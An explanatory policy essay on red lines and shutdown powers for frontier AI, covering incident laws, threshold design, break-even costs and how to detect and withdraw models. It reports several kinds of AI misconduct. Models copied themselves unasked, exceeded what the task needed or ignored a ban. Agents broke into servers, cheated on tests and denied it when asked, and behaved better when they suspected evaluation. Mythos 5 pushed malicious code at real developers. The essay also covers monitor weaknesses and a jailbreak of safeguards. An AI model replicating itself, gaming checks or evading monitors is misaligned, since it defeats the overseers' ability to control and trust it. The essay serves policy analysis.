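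Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested these laws against the Hugging Face break-in and found that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it. The three laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm above a threshold that the break-in did not meet. The other requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

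It was unclear from public information whether the models had deceived OpenAI. The test measured hacking ability and was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company, so the exclusion for tests probably did not apply. The requirement to show a higher risk of catastrophe was the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires this to be shown before a report is due, although a government often needs the report to find out whether the risk has risen.

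They recommend that developers report losses of control even when nobody is hurt, that governments learn more about unreleased models, and that officials have powers to investigate. The same information would help an authority choose the mildest measure. It has to know how a model escaped, for example, to tell whether suspending one account would be enough. As Perez points out, the California and New York laws don't give the state agencies that receive reports the power to interrupt a model. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called in August 2026 for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident.

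Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called in August 2026 for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who decides | Measure | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Any proportionate step, up to full shutdown | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
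| EU AI Act, Article 93 (applies now) | The Commission finds a measure necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | EU courts |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Systemic risk is unacceptable | Developer | No release, restriction, withdrawal or recall | None needed, as the developer decides |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Conditions the developer sets in advance | Developer | Full shutdown | None needed, as the developer decides |
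| California SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | Developer judges whether it must report | Report within 15 days | No shutdown order to appeal |
| New York and Illinois laws (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Developer judges whether it must report | Report within 72 hours | No shutdown order to appeal |

The American bill has the most detailed procedure for switching a model off, but it sets no expiry date for an order and no test for switching the model back on. Vaccine trials, which *Deployment Corrections* discusses as a precedent, have procedures for both pausing and restarting. When a participant falls ill, the company or an independent safety board can pause the trial. The board investigates and recommends whether to restart, and regulators can accept its advice or ask for more information. A shutdown law could likewise name an independent reviewer and state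 what evidence a developer must provide before its model returns.

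## The case against hard thresholds

Opponents of hard thresholds prefer a law that names the official who may shut down a model but does not specify in advance which test results require a shutdown. They want someone to weigh each model's risks against its safeguards and benefits, and to stop the model only if the risks are greater.

The best argument against hard thresholds is that an ability is dangerous only in some circumstances. Suppose two models score equally well on a test of virus design. One runs on its developer's servers, behind filters, for fifty approved vaccine laboratories. Anyone can download the other. A threshold based on the score stops both or neither, although the second is far more dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly argues that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors, such as who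 is trying to cause it.

Many developers look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to some baseline. If people can already download an equally capable model, withdrawing the new one protects hardly anyone. But developers choose different baselines, and the choice can determine whether the added risk seems acceptable. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one may find every increase acceptable, even if each release adds 5% to the risk and ten releases add 63%.

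### Rules and standards

Lawyers know this choice as one between rules and standards. A rule states in advance what the law forbids, such as driving faster than 70 miles per hour. A standard, such as a ban on careless driving, gets its exact meaning only when a court judges what a driver did. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. A rule therefore suits a situation that comes up often, because the cost of writing it is spread over many cases.

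Developing a hard threshold may cost more than it saves, because there are few frontier models to apply it to. Suppose researchers need $20 million to work out a sound threshold for cyberattack, and judging a model without one costs $1 million more than checking it against the threshold. The threshold pays for itself after 20 models. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a threshold that is out of date within a year may never be applied to that many. Anthropic, for example, revised its definition of automated AI research within months.

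*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure, and recommends making them easy to update. Any such compromise will miss some dangerous systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of a system whose training data makes it dangerous in one field even though it scores poorly on general tests.

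A rule can be detailed, however. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from whether its content is decided before or after people act. Legislators could set one limit for open weights and a higher one for hosted models with good filters, which would deal with the two virus-design models. Each refinement would make the rule more work to write.

The argument from few cases is also much weaker for behavioural red lines. One model can run as millions of agents, any of which may come across a password or a badly protected server. The question of whether an agent may enter a computer without permission therefore comes up often, and the answer changes little as models improve. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A developer can train its agents to obey a stated ban on break-ins and monitor whether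 they do, but it can only guess how a break-in would be judged afterwards.

### What AI researchers thought

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) looks back on interviews with 25 AI researchers about AI that automates AI research. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and were the basis of a study published in March 2026. Severin Field asked the researchers whether any red line in that area should lead to a major response from developers or governments.

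Nineteen of the 25 researchers gave views clear enough to classify as in favour, unsure or opposed. Six worked for frontier developers, five at universities, three elsewhere in industry and two for non-profit organisations, while three had left frontier developers. They were divided, and the groups are too small to show whether a researcher's employer affects the answer. The sample was also not random, and Field alone categorised the answers.

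Even supporters of red lines saw difficulties, and the first was how to define a line. People worry about AI that improves itself beyond human control, but an enforceable line needs something measurable, such as a score on programming tasks. A model might cross the line because it is good at those tasks, while another that speeds up real research stays below it because it is bad at one of them. One forecaster said that a line becomes "more decoupled" from the danger as it becomes more concrete.

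Another difficulty was verification, which one researcher at a frontier developer expected to be "a nightmare". Ordinary software already helps to improve AI. Compilers, for example, which turn code into machine instructions, also make AI programs run faster. So a ban on self-improvement would have to specify where the forbidden kind begins. Some researchers thought that enforcing it would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

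Another worry is timing, because a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. A former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule makes mistakes that a good judge would avoid, but everyone can see what the rule requires.

Five of the researchers clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often before Field had asked about it. The most common suggestions were to require companies to report how far they had automated their research, and to give outsiders more knowledge of the models companies use only in-house. According to Field, all the interviewees wanted the government and the public to know more, and the government to get better at forecasting and responding.

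Transparency is easier to agree on because it postpones the hardest decision, which is whether to stop a model. An official who receives a report still has to make that decision, and needs some idea of what counts as alarming. Field's own recommendations include, under the heading "Track the threshold", a government-run measure of the length of tasks AI can complete alone.

Opinion inside the companies may have shifted since the interviews. Field reports that 1,224 employees of frontier developers later signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing this development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The employees did not ask for a particular red line, so a supporter of case-by-case judgement could also have signed.

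### Lines drawn too early

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Suppose a government had banned any model whose news articles readers could not tell from human ones. GPT-3 would have crossed that threshold in 2020. In OpenAI's own tests, people correctly identified the origin of its short news articles only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The ban would have blocked GPT-3 and the later models behind ChatGPT.

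Even CeSIA's research agenda for red lines concedes that banning models at GPT-3's level would probably have been a mistake, and it warns against raising false alarms too soon. It adds that caution over GPT-2 was reasonable given what people knew then.

The example is strong evidence against an early ban but weaker evidence against early caution. OpenAI's staged release took nine months, and ending it didn't require repealing a law. The forecast was also partly right, since people now use language models to write spam and fake articles. But it would have been a mistake to assume that this harm was severe enough to justify a ban. One of Field's interviewees expected the same with automated research, saying that AI might reach a threshold and it would be "not that big of a deal".

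Supporters of red lines reply that gradual progress is the reason to have them. According to Field, the length of task AI can complete alone has doubled about every six months, on average, since 2019. After each doubling, the new model is only somewhat better than one that people already use, so a reviewer who judges each model on its own may never find a good moment to stop. CeSIA fears that developers could pass a point of no return without noticing. A line set in advance gives them a definite point at which to decide whether to continue.

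*Where are the red lines for AI?*, an early forum post in favour of such lines, accepted that there would probably be grey areas but argued that mapping them would still be useful, partly because the burden of proof would then fall on the creators of any system that looked dangerous. Russell also wants creators to bear that burden. But OpenAI could hardly have proved in 2020 that nobody would misuse GPT-3, so a strict burden of proof might have blocked that model too.

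### Incentives to look away

A hard threshold can also discourage the tests it depends on. Suppose a thorough test has a 10% chance of showing that a model is over the threshold, and stopping the model would cost its developer $2 billion. Running the test then has an expected cost of $200 million on top of its price. If the law punishes a bad result but does not require the test, the developer saves money by skipping it. Under case-by-case review, the developer can respond to a bad result with better safeguards, which weakens the incentive to avoid testing but does not remove it.

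Companies that test their models can aim for results just below a red line. French firms take on many extra duties when they reach 50 employees, and unusually many stop at 49. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) reports that bank regulators saw strategic behaviour around fixed thresholds before they reformed the Basel rules, the international standards for how much capital banks must hold.

AI developers have even more room for this because they often choose how to run the test. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test involving software vulnerabilities. A developer could test one agent, truthfully report a low score, and sell the model to customers who run it in teams.

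*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes making thresholds harder to game by tightening them when AI abilities advance quickly and relaxing them when progress slows. Developers would find it harder to time a release around a moving threshold. But they would also be less able to know a year ahead what they had to comply with, so the thresholds would lose some of the predictability that makes rules useful.

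Staying just below a threshold is not always a problem. A driver who does 69 miles per hour where the limit is 70 is complying with the law as intended. Gaming a threshold does harm when the score no longer reflects the danger, as with the single agent. Companies can also game case-by-case judgement, because a developer that expects officials to weigh the cost of a shutdown has a reason to exaggerate that cost.

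Independent testing and leniency for companies that report themselves could improve some of these incentives. Suppose outside testers have a 25% chance of finding a breach that a company has hidden. If admitting the breach costs $2 billion, hiding it is cheaper on average unless being caught costs more than $8 billion. If the law lets a company that reports itself make a supervised repair for $1 billion, that figure falls to $4 billion. Similarly, an American pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can usually avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it to a confidential NASA system within ten days.

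The testers would need to choose their own methods, or the developer could still steer them towards the single agent. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that the burden of an audit depends on the standards it uses. An audit against a badly placed threshold would enforce the wrong line more reliably.

### The break-even probability

A simple model shows when stopping is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, *H* the harm if it does, and *C* the cost of stopping it. Stopping is worthwhile when

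*p* × *H* > *C*

The break-even probability is therefore *C* divided by *H*. If stopping costs $2 billion and the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, the break-even probability is 0.2%.

This assumes that stopping removes all of the danger. If competitors would cause three-quarters of it anyway, the break-even probability rises to 0.8%. The estimate of harm matters just as much. Someone who puts the harm at $100 trillion would stop the model at a probability of 0.002%, and nobody can estimate a new model's risk that precisely.

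Suppose two experts disagree. One puts the probability at 0.01%, so the expected harm is $100 million and stopping is $1.9 billion worse than carrying on. The other puts it at 2%, so the expected harm is $20 billion and carrying on is $18 billion worse than stopping. If no available test can settle the disagreement, the decision depends on which expert's estimate is used.

A developer has a financial reason to keep a risky model in use, because it bears most of the cost of withdrawing the model but only part of the harm from a catastrophe. If withdrawal would cost the company, say, $2 billion, and a catastrophe could cost it at most its entire value of $100 billion, then withdrawal is worthwhile for the company only when the probability of catastrophe is above 2%. For society as a whole, the break-even probability is 0.2%. Between 0.2% and 2%, the company gains by keeping the model in use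 while society loses. This can happen even when the company is honest and its estimates are accurate.

Pressure can also affect the estimates. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company asked whether three months of work on the tools around the model would probably enable it to replace an entry-level researcher. Five said that it would or that the model already could. Some of their other answers were inconsistent with this, so Anthropic questioned all five again. They had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and the company reported a final count of zero out of 16. A critic objected that Anthropic had not questioned the other 11 again.

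Supporters of hard thresholds can cite this as an example of judgement shifting towards the convenient answer. Tech Policy Press describes thresholds as one of the only mechanisms that might make companies refuse to release a model. Opponents can reply that Anthropic had a threshold and still needed opinions to apply it. Jackson and colleagues found that current thresholds are largely qualitative or based on capabilities, so many allow the same kind of judgement. Publishing both the threshold and how Anthropic reached its decision did help, because it let outsiders criticise the survey.

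Whether a fixed rule does better than judgement depends on how well the line picks out dangerous models. Suppose ten models cross it. The dangerous ones each have a 2% chance of causing the trillion-dollar catastrophe, and the others a 0.01% chance. Stopping any model costs $2 billion and removes its danger, and reviewers never stop a model of the safer kind. The expected total costs are:

| Policy | One of the ten is dangerous | Five of the ten are dangerous |
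|---|---|---|
| Stop all ten | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Stop none | $20.9 billion | $100.5 billion |
| Review each, and catch half of the dangerous ones | $11.9 billion | $55.5 billion |
| Review each, and catch all of the dangerous ones | $2.9 billion | $10.5 billion |

If one in ten models that cross a threshold is dangerous, case-by-case judgement beats the rule when reviewers have more than a 5% chance of catching the dangerous one. If five in ten are dangerous, reviewers must catch about 90% of them. For a law against GPT-3, the share would have been one in ten or lower. For a ban on models that break into other people's computers, it is probably closer to five in ten, because a model that has done so once has shown that its controls can fail.

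The cost of a mistake also depends on how long the stop lasts. If stopping for a year costs $2 billion, a week costs about $38 million, and the break-even probability falls to roughly 0.004%. That holds only if reviewers can find the danger within a week and customers can manage without the model at short notice. Under those conditions, a fixed line is much easier to defend as a trigger for a short pause and a review than for permanent withdrawal. The reviewers could weigh the model's safeguards and benefits while it was switched off, and the developer would not decide alone whether a review was necessary.

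## Can a breach be defined and detected?

A red line can trigger a pause only if people can define a breach and detect one. The World Economic Forum council named clarity as one of three properties a good line should have. Self-replication is a useful test case because Russell, the Beijing scientists and the *Global Call* campaigners all want to forbid it, and because researchers have already announced that models have done it.

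### The announcement from Fudan University

In December 2024 four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two open-weights models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, had copied themselves. Both were weaker than the best commercial models of the time, but the researchers needed models they could run on their own machines. A "copy" of a hosted model would still depend on its developer's servers and would stop when the developer switched them off.

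Researchers connected two models, Qwen and Llama, to a program that let them type commands on a computer and read the results. They told each model to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and then left it alone. A trial succeeded if it ended with a second running system that worked like the first and did not depend on it. Qwen succeeded in nine trials out of ten and Llama in five, and neither refused. In one of the cruder failures, the system identified a possible conflict between programs and shut down the process that ran its own model.

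The team then tested 32 models, and 11 copied themselves at least once in ten trials (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). This time the copy had to run in a separate virtual machine, which the model obtained through a login service using details the researchers supplied in the instruction.

OpenAI and Google had recently reported that their own models could complete only a few of the steps. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' tests missed some of what the models could do. Other researchers accepted that the copies ran but doubted that this was the dangerous event people had in mind. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model that copies itself on request shows an ability rather than a risk. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air,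 Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the models already had access to the machine they copied themselves to.

Whether the Fudan models crossed a red line depends on how the line is worded. The Beijing statement limits what a system is able to do without human help, and the models copied themselves without any, so they arguably crossed its line. They would not have crossed a line on behaviour that forbids only unapproved copying, because the researchers had asked them to copy themselves.

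### Copying on request, copying unasked and surviving outside

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a more cautious approach in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of tests that splits replication into four parts: obtaining computing resources, getting the model's weights out, installing the model elsewhere and keeping it there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. This measure is generous, since a model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts would meet it. RepliBench also scores the parts separately, so a good result does not show that a model could complete all four in sequence.

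In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the whole sequence by telling models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy there. The success rate for Anthropic's models rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weights model, also reached 33%. In one demonstration, it copied itself from machine to machine through Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction.

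The 81% figure is not strictly a rate of self-replication, because Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights and installed a copy of a Qwen model instead. Under the Fudan definition, which requires the copy to work like the original, only the open-weights models replicated. The percentages also exclude refusals. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 trials, and counting those trials as failures would lower its rate from 33% to 15%. The refusals matter if a red line prohibits the behaviour, since a model that refuses has complied, but not if it prohibits the ability.

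Each server in these tests had one easy flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the models which server to attack. Few machines on the internet have the chips to run such a model. Air and colleagues think finding one of these machines that is easy to break into is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

None of this shows whether a model would copy itself without being asked. Zhang and colleagues, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, put 21 models in charge of online services and gave them ordinary goals, such as keeping response times short when traffic rose, without mentioning copying. The normal remedy for an overloaded service is to run more copies of it, and here the service was the model itself. Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in all ten trials. Claude made 20 copies in total and never more than the task needed, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded the need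 every time. More than half of the 21 models showed a marked tendency towards uncontrolled copying.

A ban on all unrequested copying would catch both models, but a ban on excessive copying would catch only Qwen. In another version of the test, the researchers kept the same goal but forbade the models to use the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, but Claude Sonnet 4, which had looked restrained before, still copied itself in all ten trials. Its conflicting instructions are a partial excuse, but it would fare worse under a rule about permission than under a rule about excess.

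*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats the model's own decision to copy itself as the direct source of the risk. Evidence of such decisions comes mostly from staged situations. Pan and colleagues showed a model a notice that a new version would replace it, and asked it to keep the system running through the upgrade. The model copied itself to another server, but the request came close to suggesting this, and they describe only one such trial. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even though the ability it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

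| What counts as a breach | Evidence | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself on request, to a machine it may use | Pan and colleagues: 11 of 32 models | Yes |
| Breaking into a prepared server and copying itself there, on request | Air and colleagues: up to 33% of trials without a refusal | Yes |
| Copying itself without being asked | Zhang and colleagues: every trial for several models, but as a normal way to do the task | Depends on what the task permits |
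| Surviving on outside servers against their owners' wishes | None of these experiments | Not shown |

*SOCK* (2025), another test of replication, grades models by level instead of passing or failing them, which would suit a graduated response. Pan and colleagues quote Russell's view that the rule should instead forbid even failed attempts, because they indicate "unacceptable intent". A ban on attempts lets a monitor act before a copy exists, but it would also cover the clumsy failures at Fudan if nobody had requested them.

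The most workable behavioural line would probably forbid any attempt to run a copy on a machine without prior permission to use it. The copies Claude made in the Shanghai test after researchers had ruled out using the cluster would breach this line, but the Fudan trials and Claude's 20 copies in the ordinary version of the Shanghai test would not. The Palisade results would matter for a capability threshold instead, because the researchers ran the exercise and had asked for every copy.

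### When "never" means ten times a day

A clear definition still leaves the problem of scale. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a model commits a forbidden act once in a million runs, where a run is one task from start to finish, and people start ten million runs a day:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 breaches a day

If a single breach triggers automatic withdrawal, the model will probably be removed within hours of release. A rival with the same fault but only 10,000 runs a day would last about 100 days on average. The rule would therefore remove popular models first, whether or not they were worse.

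The popular model would need a breach rate of about one in five billion runs to have an even chance of lasting a year. Its developer could not prove such a rate by testing, because the usual statistical standard would require about 16 billion runs without a breach, or more than four years of use at ten million runs a day.

Whether ten breaches a day are tolerable depends on the act. Ten slightly defamatory sentences call for corrections, but ten break-ins at hospitals would be a good reason not to run the model on that scale, however useful the rest of its ten million daily runs were. For less serious acts, an automatic trigger could stop each offending run and withdraw the model only if the breach rate rose above a published limit. This limit would also catch a sudden fault, such as a bad update that caused thousands of breaches in an hour.

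### A thousand false alarms for each breach

The other calculation concerns the monitor, and its numbers are illustrative too. Suppose there is one real breach in ten million runs, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in ten thousand:

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 false alarms for each real breach

The monitor correctly classifies about 99.99% of harmless runs, but an alarm has only about a one in a thousand chance of being real, even if the monitor never misses a breach.

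If one run in ten thousand raised an alarm, a trigger that shut down the whole model at each alarm would do so about a thousand times a day at ten million runs a day. A trigger that stopped only the flagged run would interrupt one run in ten thousand, which most customers would tolerate. Developers already make this kind of trade; Anthropic, for example, accepts that the filters on Claude Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests in return for a wider safety margin (*System Card*, 2026).

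People could check the alarms before anything larger happened. At ten minutes each, a thousand alarms would take about 21 reviewers an eight-hour day. A second monitor that cleared 99% of the false alarms would leave ten false alarms for each real breach, a manageable number, but it would also clear some real breaches. If both monitors were similar models, they might make the same mistakes.

Anthropic faced this problem when it searched for cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that software scanned about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents. The first scan was deliberately broad, so a flag alone could not have justified a shutdown. An earlier, narrower search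 had left out a set of records containing one of the four incidents, which dated from January 2026 and was not found until August.

Monitoring a model as it works is harder than searching old records, because the monitor has to decide before the harm is done. A common method is to have one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that such monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or a human review, but that its limits are poorly understood. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. People can also miss clues that are in plain view, as OpenAI did before the break-in at Hugging Face. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*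 that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. An automatic trigger may therefore miss more breaches next year than this year, even if no one changes it.

### Models that suspect a test

Before a model is released, testers can create thousands of opportunities for a breach and watch every one. But a test predicts behaviour only if the model would act the same way outside it. A model may act differently if it recognises that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

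Anthropic's investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models, as the forum writer cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, so a regulator needs to know how often suspicion changes its behavior.

Anthropic has a measure that comes close to this: the share of test records in which signs inside the model connect its awareness of a test to a choice it made. That share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

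*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), describes a small experiment on this question. Claude Fable 5.2, the more heavily safeguarded release of the same model, cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a regulator that allowed cheating in up to 10% of runs would pass Fable 5.2 only if the instructions said it was being tested.

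The same doubt applies to apparent progress. After Claude Mythos 5 tried to push malicious code on a real software developer during a British government test, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models behaved better in similar situations. The two explanations, reported in XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), were better training and awareness of being tested.

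In that incident the model made the opposite mistake and treated real people as part of a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real. Otherwise a developer could excuse almost any failed test.

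A failed test is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one. A failure could reasonably trigger a pause, but a pass should not be enough on its own to return a withdrawn model to use, especially if the developer has just retrained it on similar tests.

### Where a line on cheating would fall

Cheating is not on the main lists of red lines, but it is an example of a forbidden behaviour that has been measured across many models. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. A rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the score and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file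 another team was using, without reporting it.

The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A zero-tolerance rule would therefore remove all 20 models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar result from AISI's tests, in which all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it when asked.

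A limit of 1% would keep GPT-6.2 Astra and remove its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 1.1%. Few people would think that difference justifies withdrawing a product. A limit of 5% would also keep Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1% according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), but would remove Google's Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%. At 50%, Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) and Grok 4.7 (50.9%) would still fail. There is no natural place for the line in these rates, but they do show what is achievable. Google could hardly argue that Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate is unavoidable, since that model cheats nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon.

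The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of limit. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an earlier audit that found cheating in 0.3% of the records from one cybersecurity test, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Its own audit of 22 models found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. These results do not contradict each other, because the audits covered different models and counted different things. But a law that set only a limit of "less than 5%" would let a developer choose whichever measure gave the lowest rate. In the same study, strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs overall, but four models cheated more when warned.

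An average also counts a deleted file and a break-in equally. A model that often takes harmless shortcuts may be safer than one that rarely cheats but attacks a company when it does. Cheating rates are useful for comparing models and deciding which need restrictions, but a line meant to trigger withdrawal would have to count serious acts separately.

### Lines on patterns of reasoning

A breach of a red line on a single act can be detected only once a model commits the act or a test provokes it. Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, proposes drawing lines around a model's priorities instead, meaning the values it puts first, the kinds of evidence it gives weight to and the sources it relies on. A model that nearly always puts security ahead of other values might override people's rights in medicine, law and education, so one line on that pattern could replace a long list of forbidden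 outputs.

Lee measures the priorities by making models choose between two options in thousands of short scenarios. The framework has 27 warning signals. One is set off when a model chooses security in at least 95% of the scenarios that offer it, and another when power ranks among the model's top five values. Lee applied the framework to about 397,000 answers from seven models. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano set off eight signals and chose security 96.6% of the time. Four of the seven models came out as low risk.

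This approach largely avoids the arithmetic of rare breaches, because every answer provides some information and anyone can repeat the test. But Lee acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that the rankings predict what a model does when it writes freely or acts. The thresholds also come from the same seven models, so they identify unusual models, which are not necessarily dangerous. If all seven shared a harmful priority, several of the signals would not flag it. A model that recognises the questionnaire could also give the answers its testers want.

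Some signals need interpretation even when the measurement is exact. The signal for a single dominant value flagged two models: GPT-5 nano, which favoured security, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which favoured universalism, a concern for the welfare of everyone. Lee leaves it to people to judge whether such a pattern suits a model's intended use, and suggests using the results to decide which models need closer testing, which is a sensible use for a cheap questionnaire. Nobody has linked GPT-5 nano's answers to a harmful act, so choosing security in 96.6% of scenarios instead of 94% is not a good reason to withdraw it.

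## Can a model in use be withdrawn?

After a breach or a failed test, someone still has to take the model out of use. A developer can do this within hours if the model runs only on machines that the developer or its partners control, as Anthropic showed in June 2026. Withdrawing copies that other people hold is harder.

### Switching off a hosted model

A hosted model runs as many copies at once, often in several companies' data centres. To withdraw it completely, the developer has to do four things:

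1. Refuse new requests. A customer's program sends an access key, which identifies the customer, and the name of the model it wants. Revoking the key can cut the customer off from every model, so for a single model it is simpler to reject requests by name.
2. Stop the running copies. Otherwise the developer's own staff and agents could go on using the model, and long tasks that began before the cut-off might continue.
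3. Get partners to do the same. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own clouds, and smaller companies resell it.
4. Move users to another model, usually an older one, by changing the default or redirecting their requests.

All this assumes that the developer knows where the model is running and that the machines' owners will cooperate. That often isn't true of copies elsewhere:

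| Step | Open weights | Stolen weights | Agents on someone else's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse requests | Users send requests to their own copies | So does the thief | Works only if the agent relies on the hosted model |
| Stop running copies | The developer does not control the machines | The developer may not know where they are | Programs the agent has started keep running |
| Involve partners | Websites can remove the download, but existing copies still work | A cloud company can act only if it discovers the theft | The machine's owner has to find and stop the agent |
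| Move users to an older model | Users can refuse | The thief has no reason to move | The agent may carry on with the older model |

A contributor to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* objects that a kill switch "assumes a central point of control that AI deployment does not have". This is true of downloaded copies, but a developer can still reduce the use of an open-weights model. Many people use these models through a hosting company because large models need expensive chips. A few big hosts could cut most of these people off, though those who most want to keep a dangerous model would still have it.

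Cutting off a hosted model stops new commands to the agents that rely on it but, as Perez pointed out, does not cancel commands already sent. If an agent has scheduled a deletion for midnight, the deletion still happens. An agent cut off halfway through moving a company's database may leave it unusable. An agent that runs on its own copy of the weights, like the open-weights models in Palisade's experiment, can keep running without the developer.

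### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompt, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

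On Friday, 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. He told the company that it needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign national access. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

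Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the letter did not require it to cut off Americans. It did so because the requirement took effect at once and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

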